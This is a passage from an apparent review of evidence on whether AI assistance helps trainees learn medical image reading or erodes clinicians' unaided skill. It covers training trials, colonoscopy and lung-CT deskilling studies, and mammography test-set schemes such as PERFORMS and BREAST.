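To measure learning, researchers have to train one group with AI and another without it, then test both without AI. He and colleagues ran the largest such experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first, 336 medical trainees new to radiology heard a lecture on lung cancer and attended a 25-minute workshop on ten CT cases. For half of them, the workshop material included an AI's outline of each nodule, its estimated probability of cancer and several measurements. All the trainees then judged 30 scans, half from people with lung cancer.

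*Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture* describes an experiment in which 30 students looked for fractures on pelvic X-rays. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) gave dental students a one-hour lesson on judging the depth of tooth decay, with or without AI markings on the X-rays. In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026) taught ultrasound residents to grade thyroid nodules.

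| | Learners compared | Time of the unaided test | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 168 medical trainees | Straight after training | 71.0% correct | 67.8% correct |
| *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture* | 30 medical students | After training | 84.9% correct | 78.7% correct |
| Alkattan and colleagues | 79 dental students | One day later | 27.7 of 60 | 27.4 of 60 |
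| Fu and colleagues | 52 ultrasound residents | Straight after training | 14.2 of 20 | 12.5 of 20 |
| Fu and colleagues | The same residents | Four weeks later | 12.5 of 20 | 11.7 of 20 |

The gain in He's experiment was one more correct scan out of 30, and it came entirely from fewer false alarms. The AI-trained group found 75% of the cancers and the others 79%, a difference chance could explain. D-prime, calculated from these averages, rose only from about 1.0 to 1.1, so much of the change was a greater reluctance to call a nodule cancer. Trainees who had AI in the test but not in the workshop scored 75.5%, so using the AI during the test helped more than having trained with it.

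In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, some had AI for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. He and colleagues report that these trainees did better on the last 15 scans than trainees who had never had AI. This setup is the closest to a working department, where trainees use AI on real cases. But the trainees in the experiment lost the AI after 15 scans, far too soon for anyone to have become dependent on it.

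He and colleagues also simulated committees of three trainees who decided by majority vote. Voting raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for trainees who never had AI and by 2.3 for those trained with it. If the trainees' errors had been independent, voting would have raised accuracy by 7.8 and 8.7 points. Trainees who learn from the same AI may therefore be somewhat less likely to catch each other's mistakes, which would matter for double reading.

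The hip-fracture students who trained with AI improved by about nine points, but they saw the AI's marks during an extra round of practice that the other group didn't have, so either the marks or the additional practice could explain the improvement. The review in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* contrasts this result with a trial in which AI did not help medical students learn to read chest X-rays. Those students practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 for hip fractures, and their AI was less accurate because it had to identify several kinds of abnormality.

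Alkattan's dental students did not improve with either kind of lesson, so the experiment could hardly show which was better. Both groups got faster by about four minutes: the AI group went from 17.2 minutes before the lesson to 12.8 on the final test, and the other group from 19.8 to 15.8. Alkattan and colleagues credit the AI lesson with making students faster because the AI group finished the final test sooner, but that group was already faster before the lesson.

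Two other dental studies found little difference between training with and without AI. In one, 74 Danish students had AI help in their first session only, and in the second session they did no better or worse than students who had never had it (*Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education*). In the other, students trained with AI improved about as much as those given ordinary e-learning, but their results varied more (*Student Performance in Bitewing Caries Detection*). The researchers suspect this was because students used the software in different ways.

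In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 24 trainees and junior radiologists through four weekly rounds of training and exams on recognising cleft lip and palate on ultrasound. These conditions are rare, so trainees see few cases. In the exams, which they seem to have taken without AI, trainees who had trained with AI found 68–72% of the clefts in a fixed set of cases, while the other trainees found 55–63%. However, each group had only six people, and the first exam came after the first round of training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

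### AI as a tutor

An AI can give feedback on every practice case at any hour, which no senior radiologist has time to do. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with computer-aided diagnosis or with an expert. The groups' average scores were 38, 52 and 54 out of 100, respectively. Residents seem to have learned nearly as much from the computer as from the expert, although each group had only about four residents.

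A large supply of practice cases can help trainees even without AI. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 beginners studied 3,000 cases on their own. Their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, then to 75.8% when they read with AI. Testing them without AI after they had studied the cases separated the 3.2 percentage points they gained by learning from the 4.6 points the AI added. Without that test, the whole 7.8-point gain would have looked like learning.

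A chatbot can also explain material and answer questions. In a randomised trial with first-year ultrasound residents, those who used ChatGPT-4o and then discussed the material with a teacher scored highest on an exam soon afterwards (*ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*). The chatbot gave limited help with interpreting images.

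In Fu's study, a teacher showed residents that an AI could grade the same nodule differently depending on the view, and asked them to explain why and decide which view to trust. Immediately afterwards, they graded more nodules correctly than residents who had an ordinary lesson without these questions. Four weeks later, their lead had shrunk to less than one nodule in 20 and was no longer statistically significant. Because only one group was asked the questions, part of the early lead may have come from them rather than from the AI.

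### What residents want and what they are taught

Surveys show that residents want to learn about AI but few are taught about it. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 155 Turkish radiology residents in which 84.5% had no formal training in AI, and an international survey of 1,041 radiologists and residents in which 79% wanted AI included in residency programmes. In China, 78% of 3,666 residents thought that radiologists should embrace AI. These answers don't show whether residents read images less well without AI.

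Experienced readers' preparation for using AI can be brief. In Warren and colleagues' British study, readers watched a ten-minute video from the manufacturer and went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct answer. This teaches readers where a particular AI tends to fail, but a trainee would also have to learn to find cancers.

Pesapane, the Milan radiologist, has proposed nine skills to teach residents. These include forming their own reading before opening the AI's result, writing a line whenever they disagree with the AI, and noticing when they are reading faster. He remarks that none of the nine is about finding the cancer. That is a strange gap in a plan for residents, because a resident who can't find a cancer alone has little basis for overruling an AI that misses it.

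The table lists the main proposals for training and whether anyone has tested their effect on unaided skill.

| Proposal | Tested for its effect on learning? |
|---|---|
| Record a reading, then reveal the AI's result | Apparently not; researchers have tested only how it affects decisions about the case at hand |
| Hold regular sessions without AI | Apparently not |
| Teach from the AI's errors and contradictions | One trial of contradictions, with a lead that had mostly gone after four weeks |
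| Keep a log of disagreements with the AI | Apparently not |
| Show AI marks on practice cases | Several small trials, with results from no gain to a few points |
| Combine a chatbot with a human teacher | One trial, with an exam soon after the course |

The first two proposals are plausible because the trainee still commits to an answer, as in second-reader mode. They also take time, which a department that bought AI to save time may be reluctant to give up.

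Li and colleagues want future trials to compare how well AI-trained and conventionally trained residents read cases without AI, and to check whether any gains last six to twelve months. Shadow reads would be a convenient way to start. A programme could hide the AI's result from some trainees until they had committed to an answer, show it to others from the start, and have both groups read the last few hundred mammograms without it.

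## Does unaided reading get worse after the AI is switched off?

No study appears to have tested screening mammography readers without AI after months or years of routine use, so the effect on them is unknown. Evidence from other fields is limited and mixed. Three radiologists reported fewer lung nodules on chest CT scans just after they stopped using AI, but three months later they reported more than they had before they ever used it. In colonoscopy, one study found that experienced doctors detected fewer growths without AI once they had begun using it on other days, and another found no lasting change. Some of these doctors may have lost skill, but inattention or a change in what they considered worth reporting would explain the results at least as well.

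### No study in mammography

Sánchez's review could have included this kind of study, because its criteria covered readers in screening programmes and tests of unaided performance after exposure to AI. He searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence on lasting skill in only one study, of colonoscopy in Poland. He selected the studies by himself, did not aim to be exhaustive, and left out both the chest CT study and a Norwegian colonoscopy trial. He could have missed a mammography study in the same way, though there is no sign of one.

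The position is similar in ultrasound, where *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* finds no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers and calls for research to measure it. In mammography, the closest evidence comes from the radiologists in Lehman's study who read both with and without CAD, but nobody measured how well they read before they started using it. The ECG evidence also lacks this baseline.

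### Three reasons a reader might find fewer cancers

A radiologist who finds fewer cancers once the AI is switched off may have become less able to tell cancer from normal tissue, however hard she tries. People in other kinds of work have lost skills this way. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when they lost it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

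A radiologist who reads worse after the AI is switched off may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled. After years of expecting the computer to mark suspicious areas, she may search less of the breast or stop sooner, even when it is off.

Or only her threshold for flagging (her criterion) may have risen.

The table applies each explanation to the example reader from the first section. In every column she now flags 42 of the 60 cancers. The vigilance figures assume she passes one mammogram in eight with barely a glance.

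| | Lost ability | Reduced vigilance | Changed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged (48 before) | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Healthy women flagged (994 before) | 994 | about 870 | about 550 |
| d′ (2.1 before) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Time spent and area searched | The same or more | Less | The same |
| When she knows it is a test | Still worse | Close to normal | Depends on what she thinks the testers want |
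| After some months without AI | Recovers slowly, through practice | Recovers quickly | Moves with feedback, possibly past the old level |

A change in the reader's threshold for calling an image abnormal shows up in the false-alarm rate. Lost ability and reduced vigilance produce similar totals, so distinguishing them requires reading times, eye tracking, or a comparison of the reader's performance when she is alert and when she isn't. More than one of these may affect a reader at once.

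### Three radiologists and 980 chest scans

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the only study of this kind with radiologists. Three senior radiologists had reported 980 chest CT scans before their department had AI for such scans. They then used AI for about 26 months to look for lung nodules, small round spots that are occasionally early cancers. For the study, they stopped using it, and each reread the scans he or she had originally reported. They read the same scans again after three months without AI.

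Before using AI, readers had reported at least one nodule on 37.8% of the scans. The figure was 26.5% just after they stopped using it and 43.2% three months later. Compared with the original reports, the odds of reporting a nodule were 0.60 times as high just after AI use ended (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67) and 1.25 times as high three months later (1.12 to 1.40). Both differences were statistically significant, and they were mainly in scans whose largest reported nodule was 5 mm or smaller.

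This pattern could reflect a skill that faded with AI and came back with practice, but the data can't confirm that because nobody established which scans contained nodules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures describe reporting, not sensitivity or specificity. The table shows how the same totals could arise if, hypothetically, 400 of the 980 scans contained a nodule.

| | Scans reported with a nodule | If only the threshold moved | If false reports stayed the same |
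|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 370 | 320 real, 50 false | 320 real, 50 false |
| Just after AI stopped | 260 | 244 real, 16 false | 210 real, 50 false |
| Three months later | 423 | 346 real, 77 false | 373 real, 50 false |

In the middle column, the radiologists' discrimination never changes. In the last column, the share of real nodules they find falls from 80% to 53%, then rises to 93%. Three experienced radiologists are unlikely to have lost a third of their ability to detect nodules and then, within three months, become far better than they were at the start.

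The original reports are also an imperfect baseline for the rereadings. The radiologists wrote them during clinical work, where a doctor may see a 3 mm spot in a patient with severe pneumonia and not mention it. For the rereadings, they had only the images and were taking part in a study of nodules. That alone could raise the rate, and it may partly explain why the last figure is so high. It also makes the drop just after the AI stopped harder to dismiss, because the rate fell in a setting that should have raised it.

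Comparing the two rereadings avoids the difference in setting, and the gap between them is the largest in the study, at 163 scans. But by the second rereading, the radiologists had already seen every scan twice, most recently only about three months earlier. The study had no control group of radiologists who reread old scans twice without ever having used AI, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from rereading.

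AI can change how much radiologists report. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) compared reports at two Beijing hospitals before and after they introduced AI. At one of them, the share of patients with a reported nodule rose from 39.3% to 55.2%. Junior radiologists there missed fewer nodules (5.2%, down from 8.4%) but reported more false ones (9.8%, up from 2.4%), as judged by the senior radiologists who corrected their drafts. The two periods covered different patients, but a randomised trial also found more reported nodules with AI. According to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026), radiologists reported nodules in 52.9% of healthy volunteers with AI and 32.6% without it, and doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up.

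Two years of seeing every tiny spot marked could well make a radiologist readier to report such spots, which would explain why Wu's radiologists ended above their starting point. It doesn't explain the drop that came first, since a habit of reporting more should have shown up immediately. The drop more likely happened because they were still searching as if marks would appear, but this is a guess, because the published results include no reading times or eye movements. A lasting loss of ability fits the results worst, unless most of the additional nodules reported at the end were false positives.

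### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes suspicious growths. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates later develop fewer bowel cancers.

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks growths on the screen at the end of 2021, as part of a randomised trial. The software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the nineteen doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers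 compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI with 648 unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Only four doctors improved. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused without it, which corresponds to "reduced vigilance" in the table.

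Unlike the findings in the CT study, the adenomas in this one were confirmed under the microscope, so false reports can't inflate the rate. But doctors would also find fewer adenomas if they became choosier about which doubtful growths to remove, so a changed threshold remains possible.

Critics have proposed explanations other than lost skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres' workload nearly doubled, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits was more plausible.

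The workload rose because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. So the type of patient may also have changed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination is missing for more than a third of patients.

One result in the paper gives these objections some support. In the later period, the detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI at the same centres was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% recorded before AI arrived, whereas in randomised trials AI typically raises the rate by about eight percentage points. A change in patients or workload could explain this, because it would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that exposure to AI depresses unaided performance in trials generally, which makes AI look more helpful than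 it is. Both explanations fit the figures, and the study can't show which is right because no centre went without AI over the same months.

Part of the drop may be a return to the average after an unusually good three months. Before AI, the five female doctors had an unusually high rate (37.5%) and the 14 male doctors had a lower one (25.2%). Afterwards, both groups were at 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest.

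The drop, whatever its cause, was in the less dangerous growths. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), and eight cancers in the later period against six in the earlier one. The CT radiologists' reporting also changed mainly for the smallest findings. Small or less dangerous findings are the easiest to overlook and to leave alone.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the result but dispute the word "deskilling". They call it skill reallocation: once software reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting less and can put their attention into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. On this view the loss is real, but it does harm only when the software fails or is absent. The Polish data can't show whether the doctors gained anything in exchange. In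 a reply printed beside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish team described its own work as a way of generating hypotheses and asked for rigorous trials.

### Thirteen doctors in Norway

One such trial followed within a year. It was not randomised, but it measured doctors' performance after the AI was permanently withdrawn. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

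| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03).

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies can be reconciled. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A decline that lasts only as long as people keep using AI would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. This explanation also fits Wu's radiologists, whose reporting recovered within three months.

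But the Norwegian trial could easily have missed a decline. AI did not help its experienced doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it. For this group, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial excluded polyps under 5 mm. And each experienced doctor did an average of 174 colonoscopies after the AI stopped, enough to hide a dip of only a few weeks in the average.

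Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### A withdrawal trial for screening

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. The trials would need to measure any effect that carries over from one period to the next, which researchers usually treat as a nuisance in crossover trials.

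A screening programme that has not yet adopted AI could test this on a large scale. It would first record how its readers perform unaided, then randomly choose half of its centres to start using AI while the other half carried on as before. After two or three years, the AI centres would switch the software off for three months, so that all readers worked unaided at the same time and under the same rules. The two groups would then differ only in whether they had spent years with AI. Women would still get ordinary double reading during those months.

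The trial could easily measure a change in false alarms, because the average Norwegian reader does about 1,300 readings in three months, enough for a clear change of threshold to show up across a group of readers. A fall in sensitivity would be harder to detect, because those readings include only about eight cancers. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 74%, the trial would need roughly 770 cancers in each group, which means about 100 readers per group, and Norway has only 95 readers in total. The trial would need even more readers than this because decisions by the same reader tend to be similar.

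The programme could avoid this problem by mixing old mammograms with known outcomes into the ordinary lists, as Evans's team did. If each reader saw 40 old cancers, each group of 20 readers would make 800 readings of cancers. The added cases would have to be spread thinly, or cancer would become noticeably more common in the lists.

To separate lost ability from reduced vigilance, the researchers could announce some sessions as tests, leave others unannounced, and record reading times in both. If the readers who had used AI kept up with the others only in the announced sessions, they would still have the skill but not always use it. If they lagged in both, they would have lost some of it. Comparing the first two weeks with the third month would show whether either problem goes away on its own.

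Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work with the AI off. This would give a programme an ongoing record of unaided reading, but it could not replace measurements from before the programme adopted AI. The Capital Region of Denmark can no longer collect those earlier measurements because it has used AI since 2021.

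## Can test sets show whether readers keep their unaided skill?

Test sets could show whether a programme's readers as a group are losing unaided skill, but they contain too few cases to show it for one reader within a few years. Britain and Australia already run national test schemes, and scores correlate modestly with performance in real screening. But the cases change from year to year, so a falling average score may only mean that the cases got harder. No programme appears to have adapted its scheme to track unaided skill after adopting AI.

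### Britain's compulsory test

Everyone who reads screening mammograms for the NHS must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which has run for more than 30 years. It offers a set of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, 2023).

*A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test* (Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a test whose organisers choose recent British screening mammograms that are difficult to read, with far more cancers than usual. Ten breast radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, decide which breasts a reader should recall. Biopsies confirmed every cancer and every benign finding, and the normal cases were still normal three years later.

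Readers judge the set on their usual workstation. When they finish, they see the correct answer and the panel's opinion for each case, and later they learn how they compare with colleagues nationally. The scheme scores each breast separately, for sensitivity and specificity. It does not count a recall as a false alarm if the panel would also have recalled that breast.

A reader counts as an outlier if their score for cancer detection or AUC is more than one and a half times the interquartile range below the 25th percentile. If the middle half of readers scored between 80% and 92%, for example, the cut-off would be 80 − 1.5 × 12 = 62%. The organisers notify the reader and the regional quality assurance office, which can review the reader's practice or arrange more training. Between 2013 and 2016, 56 of 452 English readers were outliers at least once.

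This rule finds people who have fallen behind their colleagues. If AI lowered everyone's score by five points, the cut-off would also fall by five points, and the number of outliers would stay the same.

### Australia's test and America's audits

The Australian equivalent is BREAST (BreastScreen Reader Assessment Strategy), which the University of Sydney and the Cancer Institute New South Wales developed (*Reading High Breast Density Mammograms*). It began in 2011 and releases new 60-case sets every year (*Radiologist Self-training*). Radiologists complete a set in about two hours, at work or at a conference workshop, and earn continuing-education points. Participation seems mostly voluntary, though a lead radiologist can refer a colleague (*Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases*).

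A standard set has 20 cancers and 40 normal cases. Readers mark the location of any suspected cancer and rate it from 1 to 5, and Gandomkar and colleagues count a rating of 3 or more as a flag. According to *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers*, readers can change their answers before they see the results. A voluntary test is less suited to tracking a whole workforce, because people who suspect their reading has got worse may not take it.

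American radiologists are judged mainly on their practice records. AuntMinnie's *What factors affect radiologists' mammography interpretations?* describes a study that rated 1,223 of them on seven measures, using data from 2008 to 2019. Such records cover real patients and ordinary working conditions, but they show what radiologists decided with the help of software, so they can't show a loss of unaided skill.

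Audits are also slow. *Look how far we have come* estimates that a programme can need several years of data to judge one reader. The NHS combines audits of each reader's screening results with the PERFORMS test sets (AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*).

### Do test scores predict real screening?

PERFORMS scores predict real screening results only weakly. Among the 452 English readers, the correlation between the two was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for recall and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. The test therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in readers' detection rates.

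Part of the problem is that readers' detection rates in real screening are unreliable. A reader who did the minimum of 4,500 first reads over three years would find about 35 cancers. At that volume, chance alone would produce a standard deviation in detection rates of about 1.3 per 1,000 women, and the standard deviation among the 452 readers was 1.55. Most of the differences between readers were therefore due to chance, which even a perfect test of skill could not predict.

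The link between test scores and performance in real screening is clearer when readers are compared in groups. Outliers on PERFORMS found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for other readers. In a 2019 abstract for the British Society of Breast Radiology, Chen, James and colleagues reported that readers with high detection in real screening had higher AUCs on the test than readers with low detection and high recall. The test also separates beginners from experienced readers. In Chen's 2016 abstract for the same society, 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in a set, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers.

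In Australia, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* found that readers' results on a test set can predict how their cancer detection develops in real screening.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tested each of ten Australian readers on 200 examinations that the reader had reported in the clinic one to five years earlier. Each set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed but a colleague had found, though five sets had fewer than ten missed cancers.

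The readers' new decisions agreed fairly well with their old ones. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 is perfect), was 0.72 when they read in their own clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory with earlier mammograms available. Five other readers who judged one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77, so 0.72 and 0.73 are close to the practical maximum. Without earlier mammograms, agreement fell to 0.69. Individual readers varied more, and Soh and colleagues recommend the method only for describing groups.

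Sensitivity also tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, though not significantly. The choice of cases may explain some of the difference. When a reader missed half of a set's cancers in the clinic, some of those misses will have been momentary lapses that the reader is unlikely to repeat.

In Gur's 2008 study, nine radiologists reread their clinic cases in a laboratory. They had done better in the clinic, and their results were more alike there. A test may therefore exaggerate the differences between readers. But Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had CAD in the clinic and not in the laboratory, so the difference between the two settings may partly reflect the loss of the software. A programme that compared AI-supported screening with an unaided test would have the same problem.

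### What one sitting can show

Suppose a reader finds 85% of cancers in the long run and takes a set that contains 35. The standard error of her score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 35) = 0.06, or six percentage points.

A reader would find about 30 of the cancers in the test set on average, but her score could easily range from 26 to 34 by chance. If her sensitivity fell by five points, she would miss fewer than two more cancers on average, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

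Comparing two scores is even harder because chance affects both. If nothing about the reading had changed, 95% of differences between two scores would fall within the limits shown in the table.

| Cancers read, before and again after | Standard error of each score | Change that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one BREAST set) | 8 points | up to 22 points |
| 35 (one large PERFORMS set) | 6 points | up to 17 points |
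| 350 (one reader, ten such sets) | 1.9 points | up to 5.3 points |
| 700 (20 readers, one such set each) | 1.3 points | up to 3.7 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one reader's sensitivity from 85% to 80%, a programme would need to test that reader on about 900 cancers before the change and 900 after. With two test sets a year, each with 35 cancers, that would take about 13 years before the change and another 13 after.

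One sitting can still identify a very weak reader. On the 2019 PERFORMS set, which had 41 breasts with cancer, readers' sensitivity had a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Chance alone would produce less than six points, so the readers differed in skill, in how readily they flagged possible cancers, or in both.

Average scores are far more precise than individual readers' scores. About 600 English readers took each yearly set between 2015 and 2022, and the standard error of their average sensitivity was at most half a percentage point. A five-point decline in average sensitivity across the programme would be obvious if every set were equally difficult.

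### When the cases change every year

The sets differ in difficulty. The table gives the average results that Michalopoulou and colleagues published for England, with d-prime and the criterion calculated from them.

| PERFORMS set | Breasts with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22 | 91.3% | 83.3% | 2.3 | −0.20 |
| 2016 | 32 | 86.0% | 84.0% | 2.1 | −0.04 |
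| 2017 | 34 | 86.3% | 83.9% | 2.1 | −0.05 |
| 2018 | 39 | 92.2% | 86.0% | 2.5 | −0.17 |
| 2019 | 41 | 85.0% | 78.8% | 1.8 | −0.12 |
| 2020 | 29 | 94.9% | 78.9% | 2.4 | −0.42 |
| 2021 | 28 | 89.8% | 82.3% | 2.2 | −0.17 |
| 2022 | 16 | 92.1% | 86.2% | 2.5 | −0.16 |

English readers can't have become much worse between 2018 and 2019 and then recovered within a year, so the 2019 cases were presumably harder. A five-point loss of sensitivity would lower d-prime by about 0.2, while differences between the test sets alone seem to change it by up to 0.7.

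Readers took the 2020 test set around the COVID-19 lockdown, when the NHS paused screening. The number of women screened in England fell by 44%, from 2.12 million to 1.19 million. Readers found more cancers on the test that year than in any other, but they also raised many false alarms. Their criterion (how suspicious a case had to look before they recalled it) was by far the lowest of the eight years, but their ability to tell cancers from normal cases was within the usual range.

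Michalopoulou and colleagues think reading fewer mammograms temporarily made readers more likely to recall cases. This fits the volume studies, in which people who read less raise more false alarms. Such an effect would matter for programmes where AI does half of the readings. But the 2020 set may have contained obvious cancers and odd-looking normal breasts, and specificity had been just as low in 2019, before the pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that case difficulty may explain part of the result.

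A training experiment had the same weakness. In October 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set that taught readers which features don't need a recall. Among the 317 readers who took it and sat the regular sets before and after, specificity rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) attribute the rise to the training, but the two regular sets contained different cases, and the researchers reported no results for readers who skipped the training.

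### AI takes the readers' test

So far, researchers have mostly used these schemes to compare AI with people. In 2023 Yan Chen and her colleagues at the University of Nottingham gave a commercial AI two PERFORMS sets that 552 people had already read. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, and the AI scored 91% and 77%.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, with ten test sets from 2012 to 2023 and 1,258 readers, in which the AI did better. The AI had an AUC of 0.942, and the readers averaged 0.878. At the developer's threshold, the AI found about as many cancers as the average reader but raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 87.4% against 79.2%. The AI's maker, Lunit, funded the work.

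*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) used BREAST to test 35 readers and the researchers' own AI on 30 cases with specks of calcium. The AI found eight of the ten cancers (80%), and the readers found 63% on average. The researchers chose the AI's threshold after seeing its results on the same 30 cases, which biases the comparison in its favor.

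None of these studies tested whether people who work with AI still read as well without it. The 2025 comparison drew on 7,015 human readings of a test set, and those readings could serve as a baseline. The NHS announced its large trial of AI only in 2025, so most of these readers would have had little experience of AI in screening.

### Following unaided skill after AI arrives

A programme would first have to make sure the AI is off during the test. PERFORMS readers take the test on their clinical workstations, so a centre with AI would need to check that no scores or marks appear on the test cases. The programme would also need to record which readers use AI in their daily work, how they use it, and when they started.

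The simplest comparison is between centres with and without AI that take the same test set in the same year, because the set is then equally difficult for both. In this hypothetical example, the later set is easier.

| Average sensitivity, AI off | Set taken before any centre had AI | Set taken three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Centres that adopted AI | 86% | 88% |
| Centres that did not | 86% | 91% |

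Readers at the AI centres seem to have improved by two points, but they have fallen three points behind the others. With 400 readers in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The programme would have to compare specificity in the same way, because a stricter criterion could also explain the gap. It would also have to consider whether centres that adopted AI early differed in other ways, such as having staff shortages.

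Once every centre has AI, the programme would need anchor cases, which are old cases that reappear in later sets. PERFORMS readers see the right answers as soon as they finish, so they might remember a case when it reappears. To avoid this, the programme could give each half of its readers a different block of anchor cases, then swap the blocks a few years later. It could then compare results on identical cases without anyone seeing a case twice. With 400 readers in each half and 15 cancers in each block, a decline of two or three points would probably be detectable.

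Another option is to have the same few people read every set. Gandomkar and colleagues ranked nine BREAST sets by difficulty using the results of five similar radiologists, at least four of whom had read each set. This option would work only if the people reading every set did not lose skill, so they would have to keep reading without AI.

Regular testing may also hide the decline it is meant to measure. *Radiologist Self-training* cites research in which yearly practice with BREAST improved radiologists' performance by up to 30%. Readers who practise on test sets may keep a skill they would otherwise have lost, which is good for patients but makes their scores a poor guide to the skill of colleagues who don't practise.

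A test also shows only what readers can do when they know they are being checked. To see how carefully they read on an ordinary day, a programme could hide known cases in the routine list, as Evans's team did. In a clinic where every examination has an AI score, readers would recognise a hidden case without one, so the programme would have to switch the AI off for whole sessions and hide the cases there.

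No screening programme appears to use test sets to track whether readers keep their unaided skill. Britain's PERFORMS scheme comes closest, because readers have to take part, they all judge the same cases, and it has years of results from before AI. It has also tested readers outside Britain, in the international MyPeBS trial (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*), so countries without a scheme of their own could perhaps use it.
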